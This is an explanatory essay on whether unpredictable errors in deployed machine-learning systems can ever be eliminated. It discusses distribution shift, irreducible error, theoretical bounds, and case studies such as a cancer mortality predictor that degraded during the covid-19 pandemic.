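# Whether Unpredictable Errors in Real-World AI Use Can Ever Be Fully Eliminated

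## What it would mean to eliminate unpredictable errors

Machine learning means building a computer program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Most of what is called artificial intelligence (AI) today works this way, including spam filters, medical risk scores, chatbots and self-driving cars. Developers train such a system on a finite set of cases and test it on another finite set. They then release it into a world that keeps changing and contains far more cases than either set. Some of its answers there will be wrong, and some of those errors will surprise its developers.

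Researchers disagree about whether unpredictable errors can ever be eliminated. Some think a changing world will keep producing situations that no training set contained. Others think errors can be made rare, at a rate known in advance, or eliminated entirely in a narrow enough setting. They disagree partly because "eliminate" can mean at least four things, and partly because errors with different causes are treated as one problem.

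### Learning from examples

A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs begins as a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Developers run it on photographs that people have already labelled, score its mistakes with a formula (the loss), and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the loss. They repeat this until the answers mostly fit the labels. Nobody writes down what a dog is. The program's response to a new photograph depends on whichever patterns happened to lower the loss, and these may be reliable, like the shape of a muzzle, or accidents of the collection. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set in which the dog sits in front of grass. The program may then misclassify a dog that a child would recognise, such as one in a raincoat against a dark background.

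To find out how good the program is, developers test it on labelled photographs that they kept out of training. The average loss over $n$ cases is the empirical risk:

$$R_{emp}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its correct label, $f$ the program and $L$ the loss. Developers want to know the true risk, which is the expected loss over the whole distribution of cases, with each pair of input and label weighted by how often it occurs. Nobody can compute this directly, but if the test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as later cases, the empirical risk converges to the true risk as $n$ grows, by the law of large numbers. For example, if a program gets 3% of 10,000 test photographs wrong, its true error rate is very probably within about a third of a percentage point of 3%.

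This is a strong result, but it holds only if the later photographs come from the same distribution as the test photographs. If they don't, the test score still accurately measures performance on the original distribution, but performance on the later photographs may differ.

### How the distribution can shift

A distribution shift is a difference in statistical pattern between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts shifts by which part of the pattern changes.

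In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation between input and label, $p(y|x)$, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then has to sort cartoons of them. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the training data contained no cartoons.

Label shift is a change in how common each label is, $p(y)$, while the distribution of inputs for each label, $p(x|y)$, stays the same. For example, a clinic might use a program in January that was trained over the summer to predict from symptoms whether a patient has influenza. Influenza causes the same fever and cough in both seasons, but a much larger share of coughing patients have it in January, so the program underestimates how likely influenza is.

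Concept shift is a change in $p(y|x)$ itself, so that the same input now has a different right answer. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the examples of job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, which change over time, and the names of soft drinks, which vary across the United States. Yang and colleagues describe a user asking which team Messi plays for when the language model's training ended before 2023. The model may favour Paris Saint-Germain, although the answer is now Inter Miami. More care with the older data would not have prevented this error, because Messi had not yet changed teams when the data was collected.

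The term "concept shift" varies in meaning. Tamang and colleagues also use it, or "semantic shift," for cases where a class appears that was not in the training data. An example is a fox shown to the cat-and-dog classifier, which can only answer "cat" or "dog" and will be wrong either way. This is a case of novelty, meaning a feature of the world, or a combination of features, that neither the system nor its designers had encountered before.

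Real shifts usually combine several kinds of change. The University of Pennsylvania Health System uses an algorithm to predict which cancer patients are likely to die, to prompt doctors to discuss end-of-life preferences with them. During the covid-19 pandemic, the algorithm became 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*. The hospital discovered the decline later, through a routine technical check. A pandemic can plausibly change who comes to hospital, how many of them die and what their records look like beforehand, all at the same time.

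There is also a limit to how well any method can handle shift. Suppose the photographs stay exactly as they were but every label flips, so that "cat" now means dog. 1Cademy's *Arbitrary Distribution Shift*, a study note on the same textbook, explains that an algorithm with access only to the inputs cannot distinguish this from no change at all. The example is absurd, but the same reasoning shows that any promise about performance after a shift has to rest on some assumption about which shifts can happen.

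### Outside the distribution, or only rare

People who say that a system failed on "something it had never seen" may mean either of two things. The input may be out of distribution, meaning that the process behind the training data would never or almost never produce an input of that kind, such as a fox when the collectors gathered only cats and dogs. Or it may be an input that the process would produce given enough time, but that was not in the training sample.

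A hypothetical example shows how gaps of the latter sort can add up. Suppose a developer trains a driving system on one million independent road scenes, and a mattress lying across the lane turns up once in a million scenes. The chance that the training set contains no mattress is $(1 - 10^{-6})^{10^6}$, or about 37%. One such gap hardly matters, but roads have a long tail, a very large set of situations that are each rare but whose combined probability is too large to ignore. If 10,000 situations are each as rare as the mattress, they make up 1% of all driving, and the training set will lack about 3,700 of them. Roughly one road scene in 270 would then be of a kind the system had never trained on, even if the mix of scenes had not changed since training and nothing new had appeared on the road.

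Information that appears only rarely in training data is also one cause of hallucination, in which a language model confidently states something false, according to FlowingData, which quotes a Computerworld report on OpenAI research.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. More data from the same process will gradually fill in the long tail, and a large random test set contains tail cases at about their natural frequency, so the average score already counts failures on them even though they can't be listed in advance. But another million photographs of cats and dogs would not teach a classifier about foxes, and a test set drawn from those photographs would not measure its errors on them. In practice, the two kinds of case can be hard for an engineer to tell apart. Whether a snow-covered road sign was rare or out of distribution depends on which roads the data collectors drove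 and in which seasons, and they may not have recorded this.

### Four things "eliminate" can mean

Someone who proposes to eliminate unpredictable errors could be after any of these:

1. No errors at all. Every input within the system's remit gets a right answer.
2. A known error rate. Errors continue, but their frequency is established in advance and stays there.
3. Knowing beforehand which cases will go wrong. Before the system acts, someone can pick out the inputs on which it will fail.
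4. A limit on the harm. Errors may come at any time and anywhere, but none can do more than a fixed amount of damage.

Eliminating unpredictable errors could mean building a system that makes no errors, or knowing in advance which cases it will get wrong. In the second case the errors remain, but people can work around them. Knowing the error rate is not enough to predict individual errors. A program that guesses the tosses of a fair coin has a known error rate of one half, but nobody can say which tosses it will get wrong. Limiting harm is also a separate goal. A photo album that occasionally files a dog under "cats" may cause only a few seconds of irritation, even if nobody has measured its error rate.

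*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou et al., 2023) illustrates the gap between knowing how often a system fails and knowing when it will fail. It describes six hypothetical driving systems, A to F, with the same average performance of 62.5%. Their failures are distributed differently across a grid of how winding the road is and how foggy the air is. A simple curve (a logistic function) based only on windingness predicts A's performance quite well, and one based only on fog does the same for B. Predicting C and D requires both variables. The failures of E and F are scattered over the grid, and any formula that captured them would have to be much more complicated, if one exists.

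A buyer who knew only the average would have no reason to prefer one of these cars to another. Yet the owner of car A can leave it in the garage when the route is winding, while the owner of F has no similar way to avoid failures. Zhou and colleagues conclude that, other things being equal, the more predictable system is better. They regard full verification of general-purpose AI as no longer feasible and an average score as no longer enough. They propose adding a second model that predicts, from the features of a case, whether the first will succeed on it. Operators could then use the system only where it is predictably safe and turn the other cases away.

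Eliminating unpredictable errors is a narrower goal than predicting everything a system does. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech wants fresh wording, but it needs to know in advance whether the speech will be persuasive and inoffensive.

Predicting a failure limits harm only if somebody can act on the prediction in time. A forecast helps passengers much less if they are already halfway up a mountain when the fog comes down. A more serious problem is that the second model also learns from past cases. If it learned how bends affect car A on dry roads, the same change to icy roads that could make the car fail could also make the model's forecasts wrong.

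In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2025) describe language models that are close to system F, rather than system A. They argue that life experience lets most of us guess where other people will make mistakes, usually at the edges of what they know. The models' errors, however, came at seemingly random moments and did not cluster around particular topics, so a model might be as likely to fail at calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats. This observation comes from an essay about the models of early 2025 and is not based on measurements.

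### Errors that need no novelty

So far the trouble has come from cases that the training data lacked. Some errors would remain if it lacked nothing.

Carlos Gershenson, a complex systems researcher at Binghamton University, described such a case in The Conversation (2025). Starting in 2021, he and his students used data on more than half a million people who had attended the National Autonomous University of Mexico between 2008 and 2020. They tried to predict who would finish a degree on time, which meant within three, four or five years depending on the subject. They tested several popular classification algorithms and one they built themselves, and the best was about 80% accurate. The group also found many students with the same grades, age, gender, socioeconomic status and other recorded features, some of whom finished on time while others did not.

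If 100 students have the same record and 80 of them finish on time, a program that receives only the record must give all 100 the same answer or vary its answer at random. Its best choice is to predict "on time" for everyone, which is wrong 20 times. A larger model would still receive 100 identical records, and data on more students would only make the 80% estimate more precise. Over a whole population, the highest accuracy any classifier can reach is the average, across all records, of the share of cases with the most common outcome for that record. Statisticians call the gap between this accuracy and 100% the Bayes error.

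*The Art of Misclassification* (Franco, Febres and colleagues, *EPJ Data Science*, July 2025), a paper from Gershenson's group, presents a way to estimate that ceiling from data. The paper describes its measure in terms of entropy, a quantity for uncertainty, but the version it computes is the average, across data points, of the share of each point's nearest neighbours that belong to the most common class among them. One of its artificial problems has two classes and a single measurement $x$ between 0 and 1, with one class becoming likelier in proportion to $x$ and the other in proportion to $1-x$. The ceiling there is 75%. Large models did not exceed it, and the bigger neural network and the unconstrained random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) did worse than their smaller versions, even with plenty of data. *Data organization limits the predictability of binary classification*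 (2024) independently makes the same basic point that no classifier can be right every time where positive and negative cases overlap.

The principle is not in doubt, but estimates of the ceiling are less reliable. On several real datasets, ordinary classifiers scored above the limit that Franco and colleagues had calculated. For example, a small decision tree can perfectly learn the labels in a dataset that rates cars on six attributes, yet the estimated limit was well below the accuracy the models achieved. They attributed this mostly to small samples and a poor choice of what counts as "near". They tested artificial and public datasets, not the Mexican student records, so the 80% figure is the best accuracy reached by the algorithms the group tried, not a proven maximum. The identical records prove only that the maximum is below 100%. Gershenson's article also does not give the overall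 share of students who finished on time, so it is hard to say how much the algorithms improved on guessing the more common outcome for every student.

The ceiling on accuracy also depends on what is recorded about the students, not on the students themselves. Gershenson gives the example of a program that has only the age, weight and height of dogs. It will separate Chihuahuas from Great Danes but confuse some Alaskan malamutes with Doberman pinschers. Adding a photograph of each dog largely fixes this. The missing information is harder to get for the students, because some of what decides the outcome, such as a job loss, a pregnancy or a death in the family, may happen after the first year, when the prediction has already been made. Gershenson concludes that even data on an infinite number of students would leave errors, and he is right about a forecast made that early.

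### Unpredictable in rate, in place, or one case at a time

Errors of this kind occur at a predictable rate. If the next intake resembles the earlier ones, a program that misjudged one student in five will keep misjudging one in five, and the university can plan around that figure.

Where these errors occur is partly predictable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the students have records like those of past students who finished on time 95% of the time, and the other half have records like those of students who did so 65% of the time. Predicting "on time" for everyone gives 80% accuracy overall, and seven out of every eight errors fall in the second half. A calibrated program, meaning one whose stated probabilities match the real frequencies, would mark that half as doubtful. The university could decline to predict for those students, which would leave 95% accuracy on the rest,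 or, better still, it could offer them help.

The remaining errors are unpredictable in individual cases, because nobody can tell from the record alone which of several students with the same record will be late. For errors from overlapping data, the first goal is out of reach until someone finds a more informative measurement, the second is attainable, and the third is attainable for groups but not for individuals. The fourth depends on what the university does with a prediction. A wrong prediction does little harm if it leads to an unneeded offer of tutoring, but it does serious harm if it takes away a scholarship.

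All of this assumes that next year's students resemble previous ones. If the university rewrites its degree rules, or a recession sends more students out to work, students with the same record will finish on time at a different rate. This is a concept shift, and it can also change the error rate, which had seemed to be the one dependable number.

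## The view that a changing world makes unpredictable errors permanent

Some researchers think that changes like new degree rules or a recession will never stop, and that unpredictable errors will therefore never stop either. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The world keeps producing novelty.
2. Some of that novelty matters to the task the system performs.
3. Training on a finite set of cases does not settle how the system will behave when it meets such novelty.
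4. So nobody can foresee all of the system's errors.

Each premise has a modest version and an ambitious one. The modest versions are well supported, but they prove less than the argument's proponents sometimes want.

### Why nobody can list every new thing

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that nobody can state all the uses of an object in advance. They give the example of an engine block, which can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. The list has no natural end, because what people do with an object depends on their goals and circumstances, which keep changing. Nor can people deduce one use from another. Someone who knows that the block is heavy enough to hold down paper can't infer from this that its corners will break a coconut.

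They then draw a much broader conclusion, that no algorithm will ever find a truly new use for anything and that present methods can't produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. They argue that a computer program can only recombine the categories it got from its designers or its training data, as a child recombines Lego bricks, while living things can do the equivalent of cutting up the bricks and taping them together. The argument for permanent errors depends only on the claim about the world, which could be true even if programs were very good at improvising.

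Roli and colleagues also concede that people can always extend a formal model to include behaviour that does not fit it, although they will never finish doing so. They compare this to Kurt Gödel's proof that no consistent set of axioms for arithmetic that a computer could list settles every statement about numbers. Mathematicians still use number theory without trouble because they rarely encounter the statements its axioms cannot settle. If AI errors follow the same pattern, engineers could fix every error they found and there would always be more, but the remaining errors might be so rare that few users would ever encounter one.

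A system also won't necessarily get something wrong just because nobody listed it. A driving system that encounters an engine block in the road doesn't need information about how engine blocks can crack coconuts. It probably only needs to classify the block as a "large solid object", a category that also covers mattresses, refrigerators and objects that nobody has invented yet. A short list of categories can cover an endless list of things, provided that the differences within each category don't matter to the task.

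### Ordinary things in new combinations

On the road these differences often do matter. Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, illustrates this with two similar scenes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on a stop sign whose pole is fixed in the ground. The car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go. In the other, a construction worker is holding up the pole, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any respectable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, so the difficulty comes from how they combine.

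Familiar features can combine into new situations. If a street scene had only 30 features, each either present or absent, there would be more than a billion possible scenes. A camera can produce only a finite number of images, so in principle somebody could list them all, but the list would be far too long to use. Koopman says that the number of edge cases is infinite "for practical purposes", which is enough for the argument to hold.

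New cases can also lie between familiar ones. A system that has learned about dry and wet roads may treat a damp road as entirely dry or entirely wet. Other gaps come from where and when engineers collected the data. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it had not trained on data from rain or construction zones. Koopman also lists local customs and events that drivers have to know about, such as road closures for foot races, the first day of school, and students running across a busy road a few minutes before university classes start.

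Koopman is less helpful when he says that, equipment defects aside, a self-driving car that makes a mistake has by definition met something on which it had too little training. If that is a definition, no observation could count against it, so it can't be evidence that novelty causes errors. It also leaves out cases where more training would not have helped, such as the errors of the program that had to judge Mexican students with identical records.

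Thomas Dietterich, an emeritus professor of computer science at Oregon State University, said at a webinar that machine learning systems "tend to fail when they encounter novelty" (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). For example, a self-driving car might meet an animal or a means of transport that it has never encountered. Evidence could refute Dietterich's claim, although "tend to" allows for exceptions and some exist.

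### Whether the distribution ever settles

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, defend a more radical view of the changing world in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025). They argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, because human intelligence has to cope with complex systems, such as the weather, the stock market and conversation, that no mathematical model can predict well enough.

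*Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023) lists seven features that Landgrebe and Smith attribute to complex systems. The elements and boundaries of a complex system change over time. Different elements interact in different ways, and an element can change its function. Several physical forces act at once. An outside source of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium. The line between the system and its surroundings moves. Small initial differences can grow into large ones (chaos). The system is also non-ergodic, meaning that its path cannot be predicted from averages over its possible states.

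Landgrebe and Smith argue that human language offers "no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material" (first edition, quoted in Rapaport's 2023 *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*). If they are right, the problem goes beyond a few situations missing from the training data. A developer who tested a system on such material would be measuring something that had already begun to change, and so might not be able to establish even the system's error rate.

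Simon and Rapaport both reviewed the first edition, but the second keeps its core argument. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's own university, notes that "cannot" could mean either that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully or that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Smith claim the latter and compare it to the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. Their evidence is that existing methods fail and that eminent physicists have ruled out better ones. Smith says in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that success would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus, but Rapaport remarks that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined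 the calculus either.

Simon grants that chaos and shifting distributions make good approximations harder to find, but doubts that they make finding them impossible. He points to NASA's success in steering spacecraft to asteroids, even though in most cases nobody can exactly solve the equations for just three gravitating bodies. He also questions whether people cope with complex systems in the sense that the argument requires. Nobody can predict exactly where a hurricane will land, and flawed computer models are among the best tools people have for dealing with one. A machine can use these models too if they are good enough for coping, and if they aren't, then people can't cope either.

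These replies seriously weaken the case against AGI, but they don't show that a machine could be free of errors, because even a good enough approximation is sometimes wrong. For self-driving cars, Landgrebe and Smith ask for the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that the cars need only have fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers, and he accepts that they may have new kinds of accidents. He is defending a low error rate rather than the elimination of errors.

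### When novelty does no harm

Novelty causes errors only if it matters to the task. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, tested this in CartPole, a standard toy problem in which a program keeps a pole balanced on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The program fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves too far from the centre.

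The program receives the position and speed of the cart and the angle and rotation of the pole. It doesn't receive the strength of gravity, the length of the pole or the force of its own pushes, so it uses assumed values for these. At each step it simulates a push in each direction and picks the one it predicts will leave the pole closer to upright and motionless. Boult and colleagues then put the program in worlds where the assumed values were wrong, without letting it learn.

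Reasonable changes to gravity, the length of the pole or the strength of the push did not hurt the program's performance, which surprised the researchers. A steady sideways force on the cart did hurt it, and more so the further the real force was from the assumed one. A plausible explanation is that the program only has to choose which way to push. If the pole leans to the right, the cart usually has to move right to get back under it, whether gravity is strong or weak. The program can therefore be wrong about how fast the pole is falling and still choose the correct push, but a sideways force can change which push is correct.

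Boult and colleagues therefore measure novelty separately from regret, which is the loss from the action the program took minus the loss from the best action available. Some novelty is harmless and causes no regret. Regret is also zero when novelty defeats every program. If the sideways force is stronger than the program's own push, the pole will fall whatever the program does, so no other action would have been better.

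This refutes the claim that novelty always causes errors, but CartPole is a very easy test. The program chose between two actions, and the researchers gave it the correct equations of motion with only the constants wrong. A neural network trained on photographs has no such equations. Boult and colleagues also point out that people can measure the regret from something unknown only after they encounter it. Nobody can therefore be sure beforehand which novelties are harmless.

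### A cancer clinic during the pandemic

A mortality predictor at the University of Pennsylvania Health System shows how novelty can matter in practice. *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic* (Parikh, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) analysed 237,336 visits by cancer outpatients in 2019 and 2020. Before each visit, the program used the patient's health record from the previous six months to estimate the chance of death within 180 days. If the estimate reached 10%, the doctor got a prompt to discuss the patient's end-of-life wishes. The program had done well in an earlier test on new patients.

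They compared the 14 months before the pandemic with the second half of 2020:

| | January 2019 to February 2020 | June to December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits flagged as high-risk | 35.0% | 28.2% |
| Average predicted risk of death | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| Share of patients who died within 180 days whom the program had flagged | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| Visits by telemedicine | 0.01% | 26.4% |
| Visits with no recent laboratory tests | 17.7% | 24.1% |

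KFF Health News reported a decline of 7 percentage points, which appears to be the fall in the share of visits flagged. The share of dying patients whom the program flagged fell much further, by 16.5 points. Parikh told KFF Health News that the tool failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation that might have spared a patient unnecessary chemotherapy.

Patients in the two periods had similar ages, other illnesses, laboratory values and overall death rates, but they used the hospital differently during the pandemic. Many stayed at home, saw their doctor by video and skipped laboratory tests. In late 2020, the average predicted risk was 14.0% for visits with recent tests and 1.5% for visits without them. Before the pandemic, a patient without recent tests was perhaps usually one whose doctor saw no need for any, but now it could also be a very ill patient who was afraid to come in.

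Missing tests probably explain only part of the fall in the overall average from 13.2% to 11.0%. If the share of visits without tests had stayed at 17.7%, and the averages for visits with and without tests had each been what they were, the overall average would have been about 11.8%. That difference accounts for less than half of the fall. Parikh and colleagues say only that fewer tests and more telemedicine may have contributed, and they warn that they studied one institution and could not measure everything that affects a patient's risk.

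The decline in performance was also narrower than "worse at predicting who would die" suggests. According to the summary of the journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), neither calibration (how closely predicted risks match actual death rates) nor overall discrimination (how well the scores rank patients by risk) declined markedly. A program can keep ranking patients well while many of their predicted risks fall just below a fixed threshold of 10%, so that their doctors get no prompt. The calibration finding is harder to reconcile with a two-point fall in predicted risk while the death rate stayed about the same, so the size of the decline remains somewhat uncertain.

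Nobody who built the program before 2019 could have known that a new virus would soon keep cancer patients away from the laboratory. But a careful engineer could have asked what would happen if tests went missing for any reason, and could have found out by deleting some test results from old records. The program's weakness was therefore foreseeable even though the event that exposed it was not, and people who argue that errors are permanent often conflate the two. Still, if an engineer tries this for every input, and then for combinations of inputs, the number of cases soon explodes, as it does with Koopman's street scenes.

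### How often the world changes enough to matter

Pandemics are rare, and a predictor may run for years without a change that makes it less accurate. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a program that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate which patients will soon be hospitalized or die. In records on more than 7 million veterans, they found no significant decline on any of their measures between 2016 and 2018, and no notable change in the inputs. Between 2016 and 2020, however, the share of flagged patients who were hospitalized or died within 90 days fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which they estimate meant 18,288 more false alarms.

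Most of that fall came from a drop in bad outcomes. The share of veterans who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, but the program still flagged the riskiest tenth every year. It caught about 48% of these cases both at the start and at the end, so a larger share of its flags were false. This is close to pure label shift, which may explain why the problem persisted when Kolla and colleagues retrained the program without the inputs that had changed most.

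Harmful changes can also be mundane. *Evaluating Model Performance* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) cites earlier work on a set of intensive-care records in which predictions of death suddenly got worse in 2008, when the hospital changed its record-keeping software. The new software presumably did not affect patients' chances of survival, but the program's only information about them was what the software recorded.

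These cases fit a world with fairly long stable periods and occasional breaks, rather than one that changes so constantly that every past measurement is worthless. The veterans' program worked about equally well for two years, and its users could have relied on its measured performance throughout that time. Past data is a good guide during a stable period, but it doesn't show when the period will end.

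### What finite training leaves open

Even if the world changes in ways that matter, a system might handle the changes correctly because it learned the right general rule. The remaining premise is that nothing can ensure this. People often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, to support it.

A small example shows how the theorem works. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each labeled "yes" or "no", and a program has seen the labels of five. The other three could be labeled in $2^3 = 8$ ways, all consistent with the training data. Whatever the program guesses for those three, it gets all of them right in one of the eight cases, two right in three cases, one right in three cases, and none right in one case. Averaged over the eight cases, it gets half of the unseen labels right. A program that makes the opposite guesses has the same average, as does one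 that guesses by flipping a coin.

The arithmetic is correct, but the average gives equal weight to every conceivable world. In nearly all of them, labels are as random as coin tosses, so one labelled photograph of a cat doesn't help to label the next. People couldn't learn anything there either. The real world has regularities, and learning methods that favour simple or smooth rules do much better than chance in it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that systems will fail on novel inputs, only that data alone can't guarantee success, because every method that generalises well relies on some assumption about which worlds are likely.

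A more useful result starts from a particular old setting and a particular new one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of a program $h$ that has learned in a source setting $S$ and now works in a target setting $T$:

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda$$

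Here $\epsilon_S(h)$ is the program's error rate in the old setting, which ordinary testing measures. The middle term is a distance between the two settings. Any two programs that the learning method could have produced disagree on some fraction of old inputs and some fraction of new ones, and the distance is the largest gap between these two fractions over all such pairs. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of old and new error rates that any single one of these programs can achieve.

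To prove the limit, let $h^*$ be the program with the smallest combined error. In the new setting, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is also wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most their rate in the old setting plus the middle term. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most $\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the limit. For example, if a program's error rate is 3% in the old setting, the middle term is 4% and $\lambda$ is 2%, then its error rate in the new setting is at most 9%.

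An engineer can estimate the middle term from unlabeled new inputs if the class of programs is not too complex. But nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without labels from the new setting. In the example of the flipped cat and dog labels, a program that was perfect before the flip has zero error in the old setting, and the distance between the two sets of photographs is also zero because they are identical. Yet any answer that is right in one setting is wrong in the other, so $\lambda$ is 100%, and so is the limit. To get a low limit, Ben-David and colleagues assume that some program performs well in both settings. This is often reasonable, but an engineer can't confirm it from the old data.

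A related limit in Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, separates the sources of error more clearly. It is the sum of the best achievable error and three other terms: one for learning from a limited sample, one for changes in how inputs relate to labels, and one for changes in the inputs themselves. More training data from the old setting shrinks only the first of these three terms. A company that collected ten times as many photographs would cut that term to about a third and leave the other two unchanged.

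Both results set upper limits on how badly a program can do after a shift. A program can do far better than its limit, as the CartPole program did, so neither result implies that errors must occur. Both also require at least a sample of inputs from the new setting, which an engineer doesn't have before the change happens.

### Systems that keep learning

One reply is that training does not have to stop. Dietterich calls for an "outer loop" around machine learning systems, in which people and software detect novelties, collect data on them, retrain the system and check it again. Frueh reports that Dietterich also wants developers to gather data covering the full range of conditions in which the system will operate, rather than using whatever data their business produces. Parikh and colleagues recommend considering retraining after the pandemic, and Kolla and colleagues recommend regular monitoring.

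This is good advice, and it limits the sense in which errors can be permanent, because a novelty that harms a system in March may do no harm in December. But the loop starts only once a novelty has arrived, and the system may make errors until someone repairs it, which can take a long time. In Pennsylvania, the correct label for a visit was whether the patient died within 180 days, so the hospital could not know all the outcomes for visits on 1 June 2020 until late November. By the end of the year the program's scores had already begun to return to normal, probably because patients had gone back to routine care. A version retrained on data from the spring and summer might not have been ready until winter, and might then have made errors because conditions had changed again.

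Retraining can also fail. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help robotaxis learn to stop for school buses. He suspects that systems that learn the whole driving task at once are especially hard to correct, and he says nobody yet knows why this happens. To eliminate unforeseen errors, continued learning would have to anticipate changes, and it would then face the problem of finite data again.

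### People face novelty too

If finite experience makes unforeseen errors permanent for machines, it does so for people too. Rapaport argues that all thinking relies on partial models, because a mind that tried to represent everything would be too overwhelmed to act. Since people manage with partial models, he sees no reason machines could not.

Koopman thinks people still have an advantage. He recalls seeing a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle of it. He might have driven between them, but something looked odd, so he slowed down to give himself time to work out what it was. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a leash too thin for him to see. He had no rule for this situation. One story can't establish how often drivers notice such hazards in time, and it leaves out the drivers who don't.

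Evidence from medicine suggests that people can be slow to update their predictions when circumstances change. *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model* tested how well cancer doctors and a program (not the one in Pennsylvania) predicted which patients with advanced cancer would die within three months. The doctors made a new prediction when a patient's treatment changed, but they revised their view for only 31 patients, although the correct prognosis should have changed for 155. The program's warnings were also right more often than the doctors', and its lead was larger among patients whose treatment had changed. Treatment changes are familiar to doctors and were probably common in the program's training data, so these results don't show how well either handles truly new situations.

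The comparison with people matters when a hospital or a transport authority decides whether to use a machine. But it does not show that unforeseen errors can be eliminated. If both doctors and programs make them, a hospital will face them whichever it relies on.

### The version of the argument that survives

Unpredictable errors are permanent only if harmful novelty also keeps coming at a sufficient rate. Suppose a system has a 5% chance each year of meeting a change that causes an unforeseen error. The chance of at least one such error is about 64% over 20 years, and it approaches certainty over a long enough period. But if engineers learn enough each year to halve the annual chance, to 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on, the chance of ever having an unforeseen error is just under 10%. Most such systems would therefore never have one, even though novelty never stops.

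Whether new situations keep arising depends on the setting, and no theorem can settle it. Robotaxi companies keep moving into new cities, which brings new situations even if each city stays the same. A program that sorts parts in a closed factory may eventually stop encountering them. The argument gives no reason to think that harmful novelty must be frequent, or that machines must always handle it worse than people.

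The argument does support a narrower conclusion, that in an open setting, where nobody controls what cases the system will encounter, no amount of past data can guarantee that it will never make an unforeseen error. Any such guarantee has to assume something about how the setting can change, and the assumption may be false. So nobody can promise unconditionally that the system will make no errors, or that every failure will be identified beforehand. A promised error rate is reliable only if the assumption behind it is true. Limits on harm can be more reliable when the setting changes. The Pennsylvania hospital could have told doctors to consider the conversation with every patient whose cancer had spread, whether or not the program prompted them, and that rule would have worked during the pandemic too.

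The weak point matters more when people will accept fewer errors. George Pappas, who chaired a National Academies committee on machine learning in safety-critical systems, says in Frueh's article that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, while designers of safety-critical systems want about one error in a billion. An occasional unforeseen change adds little to an error rate of 3%. But suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the setting has changed in an unforeseen way, and that the system then fails once in a hundred cases. Its overall failure rate is then at least one in 100,000, however well it did in tests, which is 10,000 times the rate those designers want.

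## The view that errors can be made rare and their rate known

Some writers on self-driving cars accept that nobody can promise an error-free machine on an open road. They think it is enough for developers to make errors rare, measure how often they still happen, and compare that rate with the error rate of people doing the same job. An insurance company similarly can't say which of its customers will crash next year, but it can predict fairly accurately how many will and set its prices accordingly.

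In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, a July 2026 essay for the magazine Noema, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argues that the public holds machines to a standard it has never applied to people. Nearly every driver believes they are better than average, so they compare a driverless car with an imaginary version of themselves and conclude that the car is worse. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier agrees that people treat a death caused by a computer differently from one caused by a person, but he expects this to change.

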